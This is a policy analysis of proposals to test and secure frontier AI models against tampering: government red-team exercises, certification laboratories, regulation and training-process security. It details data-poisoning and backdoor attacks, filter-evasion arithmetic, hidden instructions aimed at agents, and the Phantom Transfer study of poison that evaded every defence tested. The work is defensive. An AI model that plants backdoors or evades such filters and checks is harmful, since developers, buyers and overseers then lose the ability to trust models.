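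In December 1998, a year and a half after the exercise, the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks, which later became part of US Cyber Command. The task force's first commander, John Campbell, told reporters that it grew out of Eligible Receiver and that Solar Sunrise had reinforced the lesson, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). Banerjee and Aarne fairly credit the exercise with directly catalysing the task force, but they don't mention the role of Solar Sunrise, the intrusions carried out by teenagers.

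Eligible Receiver is good evidence that a successful attack can get the attention of leaders who have ignored written warnings. Hamre had previously told Minihan that his briefing on the subject was giving him a headache. The exercise is weaker evidence about AI tampering, because it mostly exposed bad passwords and a missing chain of command, which the Pentagon knew how to fix on networks it owned. An AI company that learned its models were easy to poison might not know what to do about it.

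### The AI Security Office

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, published by the Institute for Progress, proposes a $250 million pilot modelled loosely on Eligible Receiver. The "sleeper agents" are models with backdoors. Unlike the institute's earlier test bed for government purchases, the pilot would have testers target the companies that build frontier models.

The Defense and Commerce departments would create an AI Security Office by agreement, and their secretaries would choose its director. One deputy, on loan from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run the red and blue teams. Another, from NIST, would deal with AI companies and standards bodies. A committee of the deputy defense secretary, the head of NIST and a deputy national security adviser would meet quarterly and vote on new projects and budget changes. The office would send Congress a classified annual report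 and a public technical one.

The red teams would try to poison sources of training data with harmless, detectable material. They would also try to gain access to the companies' AI systems, weights and deployment infrastructure. The blue teams would try to detect and block the poisoning, advise companies on network, physical and personnel security, and forecast where government and industry will soon depend on AI.

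The office would employ fewer than 200 people and pay outsiders to do about 80% of the work. The first round of contracts would include fourteen worth $10 million each for the teams and three worth $15 million each for secure computing, a total of $185 million. The suggested attackers include the NSA's AI Security Center, security firms such as Trail of Bits, and the best pseudonymous jailbreakers on Twitter. The defenders could include safety researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Using outsiders would avoid much of the recruitment problem a government laboratory faces, since the specialists could keep their jobs and salaries.

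The schedule is very fast:

| Day | Planned steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | The departments sign the agreement |
| 30 | The office receives its money, swears in its leaders and calls for proposals |
| 60 | The office awards contracts, and red teams start poisoning data |
| 150 | The teams hold the main exercise and finish classified surveys of attacks and defences |
| 180 | Red teams demonstrate poisoning in released models, and the office declassifies summaries of the surveys |

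The step on day 180 looks unrealistic for pretraining, because a developer would have to collect the poisoned text, train a model on it, post-train it and release it within four months. The red teams could perhaps meet the deadline by poisoning post-training data, or web pages that a chatbot looks up, but those are different attacks.

Poison on the public web would also reach every other developer that scraped the same pages, including ones that never agreed to take part. Miyazono requires the poison to be harmless and detectable, which limits the damage, but a real attacker would make the poison as hard to detect as possible.

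Miyazono would judge the pilot by the quality of its surveys and forecasts, how well the poisoning worked, and the value of the main exercise. None of these criteria specifies how much of the poison the defenders should catch. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing billions of dollars over several years. The programme would include attacks on chip supply chains, attempts to trick company staff, and harmless code words planted in real frontier models.

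### Banerjee and Aarne's design

Banerjee and Aarne give less detail about money and management but more about the attacks. They observe that tampering usually takes two steps. The attacker first gets into the company's infrastructure, by hacking, stolen credentials or an insider, and then uses that access to sabotage or subvert a model. Someone who poisons public web pages can skip the first step. Government hackers are good at breaking in but usually know little about training models, and the reverse is true of machine-learning security specialists. Because few people can do both, Banerjee and Aarne would test the two steps separately.

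The Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies would run the programme. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach an AI company's training data, computing clusters and development systems. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with a level of access that assumes a break-in has already happened, and try to corrupt a model.

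The specialist firms would attack a replica of the company's training system on isolated computers, starting from representative checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). An attack on a real training run could permanently ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing.

In the first round, the attackers would have full access, know all the defences and have plenty of time. The organisers would then remove these advantages in later rounds and note when the defenders start to win. If the defenders fail until the attackers no longer know how the data filters work, and then catch most of the poison, the company would learn that it must keep its filters secret. If the defenders still lose against an attacker with only a contractor's access, restricting access for senior engineers won't be enough.

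This is a sensible way to find out which defences matter, but the defenders gain experience over the rounds while the attackers lose advantages, so a defender win in a late round could be due to either change. To tell which, the organisers could repeat an early round at the end or bring in new defenders.

The programme would begin with one or two large AI companies that volunteered, then add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers with federal contracts above a dollar threshold, or for those the government designates as critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne do not name the threshold. The findings could also inform the integrity standards they want from NIST.

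### Problems with the exercises

Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to test the poisoning of pretraining data. The poison has to survive post-training, so the red team can't tell immediately whether the attack has worked. If the attack works on a real model and the resulting behaviour is hard to remove, the company might have to restart training, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic.

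A full-size replica would avoid that risk but cost roughly as much as training the original. A small one would be affordable, but its results might not carry over to the real model, since studies by Hu et al. and Graf et al. disagree on whether poison survives post-training better in larger or smaller models. One compromise would be to copy a real checkpoint from late in pretraining and finish training the copy separately on data that includes poisoned text. That would test poison that arrives late but not poison spread through the whole run.

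The gap matters because outsiders can attack pretraining more easily than any other stage. The exercises would work best for post-training, so they would mainly test defences against insiders.

Replicas also lose some realism at every stage, and Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that they would be realistic enough. A replica can show whether a filter catches a poisoned file, but it is worse at showing whether a tired engineer would notice an unexplained change to a dataset, because everyone working on the replica knows that an attack is coming. Eligible Receiver exposed so much partly because the officers running the networks had no warning. Miyazono's main exercise is scheduled in advance, but the teams testing infrastructure could attack without notice, provided a few people at the company knew, much as the NSA's lawyers did in 1997.

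Testing the two stages of an attack separately leaves another gap. One team might show that it can reach the training data, and another that someone with that access could plant a backdoor, but neither would have shown that the same attackers could do both undetected. A company could fairly object that its monitoring would have caught them between the two stages. A few joint exercises covering both stages would help settle the question.

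Even a perfect exercise tests a company's defences rather than the models it already sells. The company might stop every attack in 2027 and still be selling a model that someone poisoned in 2026. Eligible Receiver did uncover real intruders, but only by luck. This limitation is most serious when the suspect is the chief executive, who would have to approve the exercise. A red team could play a disloyal executive with the same power to override security controls and see whether staff objected, but that would not establish what the actual executive had done.

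Companies may also hesitate to volunteer because they would be showing their worst security failures to a government that buys from them. RAND points to competitive pressures, even though some developers have made voluntary security commitments. Requiring participation for large federal contracts would give companies a reason to join, but the requirement would not cover a frontier developer that sells little to the government unless officials designated that developer as critical infrastructure.

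Secrecy is a harder trade-off. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified so that attackers can't use them as instructions, and anonymised lessons shared with the other participants. With only one or two companies in the pilot, it would be easy to guess whose lessons they were, so the organisers might have to remove the useful details. Customers would learn very little whether or not those details were removed.

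Such secrecy can last for decades. Martelle reports that Michael Sare, who led the red team in Eligible Receiver, was still campaigning for full declassification more than twenty years later. Public accounts disagree about what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reported that the team really had penetrated the computers controlling city power grids, but the official briefing contradicts this. More recently, smaller AI companies have objected to Washington keeping its AI rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

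A company needs time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. Miyazono handles this better by having the office set a declassification timetable in advance, although the first summaries would cover general surveys of attacks and defences, not how a particular company performed.

### Exercises held by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have held a tampering exercise inside an AI company, though a classified one could have taken place. The AI Security Office and Banerjee and Aarne's programme are both still proposals.

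The US government has instead been building closer ties with developers to test what their models can do. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order, a company may give the government access to a model with advanced hacking skills for up to 30 days before wider release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The White House completed the voluntary testing framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). These tests do not check whether someone could have tampered with a model's training, but the security clearances and legal agreements they require would make an attack exercise easier to arrange.

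In June, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The bill lists the poisoning of training data and checkpoints among the incidents it covers. It would also require realistic testing, under attack where feasible, before the Pentagon used AI for its most consequential tasks. However, this requirement applies to the military's own uses of AI, and a contractor could meet it without giving a red team access to its training systems.

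Companies are studying these attacks themselves. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's AI Red Team and Defender researchers (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. At least one large company therefore has the skills for an exercise. The proposals would add attackers from outside the company and a count of how often its defenders caught them.

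## The case for independent laboratories that issue findings

A developer could learn a lot about its defences from attack exercises, but its customers would learn almost nothing because the results would stay secret. A hospital choosing an AI system needs a test result it can read before it signs the contract. Buyers of smart cards and network equipment already get such results from commercial laboratories, which test products using a common method for a fee. The same arrangement could work for AI, with many laboratories instead of one.

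The main advantage of independent laboratories is capacity. Even the largest version of CAISI+, with 150 technical staff, could examine only a small fraction of the AI products on sale, whereas commercial laboratories can charge clients for the work and hire as demand grows. Having many laboratories also protects against political interference, because the White House could tell CAISI to stop publishing its reviews but would struggle to silence twenty laboratories in several countries. Foreign buyers may also prefer a laboratory in their own country to one inside an American intelligence agency.

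### Accreditation and certification

A certification body that relies on a laboratory's report needs to know that the laboratory is competent. An accreditation body checks this by inspecting the laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, and can suspend a laboratory that falls short. Accreditation covers only particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure radio interference can't use that status to sell tests of chatbots.

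Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a method competently, but it doesn't improve a poor method. Laboratories have well-established methods for measuring radio interference, but none for showing that a large language model has no backdoor.

IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), recommends that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI models rigorously before using them in critical systems. This recommendation only partly supports outside certification, because an in-house red team would also satisfy it.

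The same report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models. It adds that defenders who find a backdoor and try to remove it still cannot be certain the model is clean. A certification body could therefore honestly vouch only for the tests it had run.

### The Common Criteria

The best-documented precedent is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. North American and European governments created it in the 1990s by merging their separate schemes.

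The vendor first writes a document called a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, its security functions and the conditions in which customers will use it. The vendor then hires a licensed laboratory to examine the product against that document. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Evaluation levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is.

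More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates under the scheme, at least for the lower levels and for certain standard product types, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in every market. The scheme has worked best for the chips in bank cards and passports. European laboratories that test these chips share a catalogue of known attacks and try them on the actual hardware.

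Certificates for complicated software have been less useful. Windows 2000 received one at level 4 in October 2002, but the evaluation assumed that users were well managed, were not hostile, and might breach security only casually or by accident. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but most customers were connected to a network where hostile strangers could reach them.

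Even the chip laboratories have missed serious flaws. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), from the French security company NinjaLab, describes a weakness in the chip maker Infineon's cryptographic software that could let someone with physical access to a device and suitable equipment extract a secret key from it. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. The laboratories knew the general type of attack and had the hardware to test. A laboratory looking for an unknown trigger in a language model would have a harder job and less experience to draw on.

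There is also no good evidence of how much safer the scheme made products overall. The US Government Accountability Office (2006), in *Information Assurance*, reported that the American part of the scheme lacked performance measures and that its effectiveness was difficult to document. An AI scheme could avoid this problem by recording from the start which faults its laboratories find, which of those developers fix, and which faults turn up after certification.

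### Russia's proposed proving grounds

Russia's plan is closer to a network of commercial laboratories than any of the American proposals are. In late October 2026, a government working group on AI produced a draft concept for trust in AI systems. The full text is not public, but sources in the digital ministry and an IT company confirmed to a Russian newspaper that it is genuine. *Доверяй, но взламывай. IT-компании предложили проверять безопасность ИИ на специальных полигонах* (Antipov, 2026) describes the main provisions.

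Independent laboratories would test AI systems at proving grounds that reproduce the conditions in which customers will use them. They would simulate threats, run an agreed set of tests and issue a finding that lists the characteristics they confirmed and the limitations they found. A system that did its assigned job and met the security requirements could receive "trusted" status, whether or not it was Russian. Russia has separate categories for "national" and "sovereign" models, with rules on origin that take effect on 1 March 2027.

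Testing under realistic conditions would avoid the weakness in the Windows 2000 certificate, provided the laboratory chose the conditions. If the vendor could specify a friendly environment for the test, the proving ground's results would have the same weakness and cost more to produce.

The draft pays particular attention to agents. Laboratories would check what an agent has permission to do, whether an attacker can change its instructions, and whether someone can undo its actions. If an agent handles a company's invoices, testers could check that it can read the accounts but not approve payments, send it an invoice containing hidden instructions, and then try to reverse whatever it did. They can restore an altered record from a backup, but they may not be able to recover money that has left the account. The company could then require human approval for payments.

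The permission and reversal checks are probably the best part of the plan. They have fairly clear answers, and they limit the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet. Resistance to altered instructions is much harder to certify, because an agent may withstand every attack the laboratory tries and still fail against a new one. In a May 2026 presentation (*Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ*), Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, of a Russian Academy of Sciences institute, argued that requirements for trusted AI must match what existing technology can do. They added that people were already ignoring proposals that lacked clear criteria and tools for checking them.

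The plan has no legal force so far. The digital ministry told reporters that it is advisory and adds no compulsory tests. The government would still have to decide the legal status of the companies running the proving grounds and the legal weight of the laboratories' findings. Until then, Antipov reports, the findings would be technical documents about test results.

A separate plan from August 2026 could give a voluntary finding commercial value. Laboratories would check whether models seeking national or sovereign status comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Developers would not have to take part, but BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reports that a favourable finding would open the way to state support, including government contracts. If the same laboratories also tested security, buyers would need to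 know whether a system had passed a security test or an ideological one.

The drafting process also raises doubts about independence. The document builds on the work of an AI security research consortium, whose members supplied more than half of the working group. Companies in the field know which tests are practical, but they also have an interest in tests their own products can pass.

### The EU AI Act

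Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to make a model err. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

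Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers most of the attacks that a testing facility would look for, but its phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits poorly with a backdoor that a company's own management ordered. The article is also limited to high-risk systems and doesn't apply to every general-purpose model. The Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, including requirements for adversarial testing and cybersecurity.

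Developers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late.

| Provision | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 84, on EU testing support | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15, for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
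| Article 15, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the rules take effect do not have to comply unless the developer significantly changes their design. A hiring system that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain on the market for years without meeting Article 15. The regulation also moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

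Outside laboratories would have a smaller role than the term "conformity assessment" suggests. Among the Annex III uses, the testing organisations called notified bodies currently cover only biometric systems. Developers of other systems on that list do their own assessments. Products under Annex I follow their own sector's procedures, some of which also let the manufacturer do the assessment if it applies official standards. If a system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general product-security law, its manufacturer can use that law's required declaration to show compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as long as the declaration covers them.

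The European Commission's *Article 84* page requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test products when the Commission or a national authority asked, develop new methods of analysis and give technical advice. According to EuroAccess, a guide to EU funding, they would serve only public authorities. Such a laboratory could check a suspicious system after it had gone on sale, without depending on the developer for business.

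This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. No public record of a designation had appeared by early December 2026. The Commission did fund preparatory work. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* reproduces a call, which closed in May 2024, for a €1.5 million pilot to develop and try out test procedures, train officials and recommend a long-term design. That budget was about a hundredth of the lowest estimate for setting up CAISI+. It was enough to plan a laboratory for frontier models but not to build one.

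The EU has other testing programmes that people could mistake for the one under Article 84. The European Commission and member states have put more than €220 million into facilities where developers can try out AI products for farming, health and other sectors. In July 2026 the Commission also published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which would create an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models and build secure testing environments, according to MLex's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity, AI sets out model evaluations* (2026). These programmes could supply staff or equipment for Article 84, but they don't amount to a designation under it.

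### China's evaluations

China already tests models and issues certificates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. For its first evaluations of 2026, it invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories, covering models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. Individual tests examine products such as coding models and AI smartphones.

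In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated the risk as "controllable" for one, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. These bad marks for Chinese companies are some evidence against the suspicion that a state institute would approve everything.

However, most of the results in CAICT's later research report are anonymous. The report describes a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attempts to manipulate it, but doesn't name the model, so customers can't tell which one to avoid. ChinAI credits CAICT's partnership with the Chinese AI Industry Alliance for getting companies to take part. Their cooperation may depend partly on anonymity, since a company has less to fear from a bad result that customers can't connect to its product.

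The industry ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre started a separate benchmark in the second half of 2026. According to a South China Morning Post report reprinted by BIIA, a trade body for business information companies, the centre considers existing frameworks inadequate. Its benchmark would cover 31 risks and assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The tests would combine human oversight with stress testing and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks it.

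The plan includes jailbreaks, but the report does not mention poisoning or backdoors, so a good score would be little evidence that a model is free of either. The centre also asked companies to help build the benchmark. Common tests would make models easier to compare, but only if developers could not see the questions in advance.

### Who pays the laboratory

Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses the laboratory and pays it. The laboratory wants repeat business, and a vendor whose product fails can take its next product to another laboratory. Even a laboratory that never issues a false certificate has a reason to interpret unclear rules generously and to stop looking for flaws once it has run the required tests. Much of the arrangement's appeal is that it saves the government money.

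No comparable data exist for AI laboratories, but the problem is familiar in other industries. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

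The researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI model, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Even so, the experiment suggests that a scheme can keep private testers and charge companies for the testing without letting each company choose its own tester.

The EU has adopted part of this approach in its amended rules. Where the European AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The developer still pays that body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This removes much of the incentive to please the client. The rule will apply to few systems, because most high-risk systems either do not need an outside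 assessment or have another supervisor.

Publishing failures would help too. If a scheme lists only the products that passed, a company can withdraw after a bad result, fix the one fault the laboratory found and try another laboratory. A public register of every test started would make that harder, although companies might avoid a voluntary scheme that had one.

### Uneven quality

More laboratories mean more testing capacity, but also more variation in skill. If every certificate carries the same weight, vendors have a reason to pick the least demanding laboratory, even when all the laboratories follow the rules.

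Skill in one area may not carry over to another. Reese and colleagues found that backdoor detection methods for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another, such as language processing. The EU will use a list of codes to specify which types of product and AI technology each notified body is competent to assess. To get assessments started, it has also temporarily allowed bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI inside those products, though some of these bodies will know very little about poisoned training data. They must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

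An accreditation body could check this directly by sending every laboratory the same set of models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and counting the correct answers. Other kinds of laboratory already take such proficiency tests. The samples can be inexpensive to make, as BadSeek showed. The accreditation body would have to make new ones regularly, because laboratories would learn to recognise the old ones. A good score would show that a laboratory can find backdoors like those in the samples, though a capable attacker might use a different kind. Even so, the score would give buyers a better reason to trust the laboratory than a neat set of procedures would.

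### Liability for a wrong finding

The Russian discussion is unusually direct about who should be responsible for later failures. The fund that administers the AI security consortium told reporters that a favourable finding confirms a system's properties only within the tests performed. In its view, the laboratory should be responsible for following the method and reporting accurately, while the owner of the information system that uses the AI should be responsible for the decision to install it, the conditions of use and any remaining risks. Experts quoted by Antipov add that the developer and the company that installed the system would also be liable. To recover losses from the laboratory, a customer would have to prove that the laboratory broke a rule and thereby caused the damage.

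This division is reasonable, since a laboratory can't control what permissions a customer later gives an agent. But it leaves customers with little protection against a backdoor. If the agreed method rarely finds backdoors, the laboratory can follow it perfectly, miss one and owe nothing. Common Criteria certificates are similarly limited, and state that they are not a warranty of the product.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that certified its quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, but must act when evidence suggests that something is wrong. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An AI testing laboratory might face a similar claim if it ignored a strange result,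 but would be much harder to sue if it had seen no warning signs.

People would also argue about which model the laboratory had tested. A developer could submit a clean copy and sell a different one, or an intruder could swap the model a month later. If the laboratory printed the weights' cryptographic fingerprint in its report, customers who run the model on their own computers could check their copy against it. Those who use the model over the internet would have to rely on the developer or an outside inspector.

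## The case for securing the training process first

A customer can use a matching fingerprint to confirm that a model is the one the laboratory tested, but the laboratory may have missed a backdoor. Some policy analysts therefore want money and effort to go first into preventing tampering during data collection and training.

Like the advocates of attack exercises, they argue that a clean test result proves little. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, writes that current methods of detecting tampering are unreliable and that backdoors are hard to remove even once found. Testing a finished frontier model also reveals problems late, when the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again, which only helps if it knows what data to leave out. Retraining costs vastly more than cancelling a stolen password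 before someone uses it to tamper with the model.

### Three versions of the argument

Sherman argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Atlantic Council, 2025) that most threats to AI data are ordinary threats to data. A company that encrypts its customer records and limits who can open them can do the same for training data and weights, using existing standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. He thinks policymakers in Washington keep focusing on one component at a time. Around 2018 they focused on the quantity of training data, and now they focus on model weights, while other parts, such as test data and the software that connects models to other programs, get less attention.

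He also wants organisations to "Know Your Supplier", much as banks must know their customers. If a university website offers a dataset, a developer should find out whether the university made it, and whether strangers can upload files to the same page.

Sherman admits that encryption and access controls can't stop poisoned data on a public web page that the developer chooses to collect, and can't reveal a backdoor in a model. For these problems he wants better filters and thorough testing of models. They are the main problems a testing facility would work on, so his argument is much stronger for theft and break-ins than for poisoning by outsiders. He leaves out agents because their permissions complicate the analysis.

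Mahmood concentrates on agents and would rely more on requirements. He would have the Pentagon buy AI only from developers that meet standards for staff vetting, cybersecurity, data centres, data filtering and model audits. The 2026 defence act already requires a security framework for the Pentagon's AI contractors. He points out, however, that it sets no deadline and doesn't cover developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon. He suggests that Congress impose minimum standards on all large developers within a few months of passing a law. He would also protect employees who report security failures, which is one of the few preventive measures that might work against a chief executive who ordered a backdoor.

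Organisations that use agents would get guidance on limiting what an agent can read, isolating the computer it runs on, and logging and monitoring its actions. These steps don't prevent poisoning, but they limit the damage if it succeeds. Mahmood also proposes spending tens of millions of dollars a year on research. He considers audits unreliable but still asks for them before release, along with government red-team exercises. This is reasonable because even a weak test can catch a careless attacker.

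The third version puts research priorities before institutions. In a Federation of American Scientists memo, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) observes that much of the expertise is now in universities, startups and AI companies rather than government laboratories. The government would first agree on the most important research problems. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would then lead a consortium with companies and universities. A fellowship programme, costing about $40 million a year including grants, would train researchers and fund small projects quickly. Kraprayoon argues that companies fix faults that annoy their customers but are likely to underinvest in the years of research needed to protect AI infrastructure from hostile states.

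However, the memo lists better evaluations among its priorities and doesn't mention data poisoning or filters. It is a stronger argument for putting research before new institutions than for putting prevention before testing. The Federation also published the plans for CAISI+ and the National AI Laboratory, so it is hard to count it as an opponent of either.

All three versions look cheap compared with CAISI+, partly because developers would pay for most of the security themselves. None of the three authors estimates how much developers would pay.

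### The UK minister's remark

In September 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seemed to agree. He told Fortune that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

Narayan was answering a question about a former Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He cited the dangers of cyberattacks, biochemical threats and models that go beyond what people asked them to do. Stan reports nothing from him about poisoned data or the security of training. He also said that no country was better placed than the UK to test models. His answer supports doing more than testing, but it is not evidence that the UK government wants to secure training first.

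### Records, access controls and signatures

Banerjee and Aarne give the most detailed list of preventive measures. It starts with provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from and what the developer did to it. For a web page, the record would include the address, the time of collection and every later change. For synthetic data, it would include the name of the model that generated it.

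If the developer later discovers that a website was planting poisoned data, good records let it find everything it took from that site and work out which models were trained on it. A cryptographic fingerprint of each page would also reveal the change if an attacker bought a domain that developers use as a source and quietly altered its pages, a tactic Mahmood mentions. But accurate records can't show that a page was harmless in the first place.

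Access controls protect the data after collection. Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to approve any change to a dataset, and they want the data kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. They would protect the filters in the same way, because an intruder could replace a good filter with a worse one. They also suggest giving different teams different parts of the filtering system, so that no single insider could explain all of it to an attacker. Dividing the system would slow the work and might make the filters worse. Approval by two people also offers little protection from a chief executive if the second person can't safely refuse.

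Signed checkpoints protect the weights. The developer runs a saved copy of the model through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters even one weight. The developer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. An intruder who swapped the file would also need the key to pass the check.

Comparing weights with an approved version works well for a finished model because its weights stay the same. During training they change at every step, so there is no approved version to compare them with. A developer could save a copy at each step, but at two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 10 terabytes, and 100,000 copies would need a million terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne see more promise in making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it and check the result, though this still needs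 research.

Neither method helps if the poison was in data the developer chose to use, because the developer would sign the model without knowing it was poisoned.

### The filter arithmetic

Filters have to deal with that poison. Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 287 million tokens for a filter that catches 99.9% comes from a simple calculation. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 poisoned tokens, must reach the model. If a filter catches a fraction c of the poison, the attacker has to supply:

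287,500 ÷ (1 − c) tokens

The hypothetical model trains on 100 trillion tokens, so even the amount of poisoned data needed to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of it is a tiny share of the total.

Souly and colleagues actually report an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the totals by almost half:

| Poison caught | Documents to supply | Tokens, at 1,150 per document | Tokens, at 1,680 per document | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
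|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 420,000 | 0.0000003–0.0000004% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million | 0.00003–0.00004% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 420 million | 0.0003–0.0004% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 4.2 billion | 0.003–0.004% |

At these percentages, someone reading samples would be unlikely to find the poison. With 250,000 poisoned documents in the unfiltered collection, about one document in 350,000 would be poisoned, assuming clean documents are the same length. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 3% chance of seeing one.

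But the percentages also make the attack look easier than it is. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the comments an attacker posts on suitable pages would survive ordinary processing. An attacker would therefore need to post about 6,300 comments if the developer had no special filter for poison, and about 6.3 million if a filter caught 99.9% of the comments that survived. A state could perhaps post millions of comments, but somebody would be more likely to notice.

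The calculation's most important assumption is that Souly and colleagues' result would hold for a far larger model, for a backdoor more useful than gibberish, and after realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues' harmful backdoor reliably survived post-training, but they poisoned 0.1% of the training text. If an attacker needed to poison that share of a 100-trillion-token collection, and a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker would have to supply 100 trillion tokens, as much text as the whole collection. Nobody knows which result is closer to what an attack on a frontier model would require, so the calculation can't yet show whether a 99.9% filter is far too weak or more than enough.

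Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of clean text would discard a trillion clean tokens to catch 287 million poisoned ones, or about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one. That is far too much text for people to check by hand.

Finally, the formula treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could write 250 documents that all got through. But a developer who caught one document from a mass-produced batch might find the others by their similarity.

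Existing filters can fall far short of 99.9%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test on poisoned fine-tuning examples, with false alarms limited to 5%. One filter looked for text that a small language model predicted poorly. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. A filter that looked for unusually predictable text might have done better, but a defender would have to know in advance to look for it.

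Developers can also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed crude poison, including the kind that teaches a model to write gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of planted claims written in natural language. Rewriting might therefore stop the attack the arithmetic is based on but let subtler ones through.

### Poison that looks harmless

A filter can fail even when the defender knows exactly how the attacker made the poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had one model write short answers to ordinary questions while secretly favouring a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed any answers that revealed the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers picked up the same preference.

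The attack survived all 11 defences that the researchers applied to the data. A judge model with a full description of the attack flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model reword every answer usually weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it. Even a classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped the attack for only one of four subjects.

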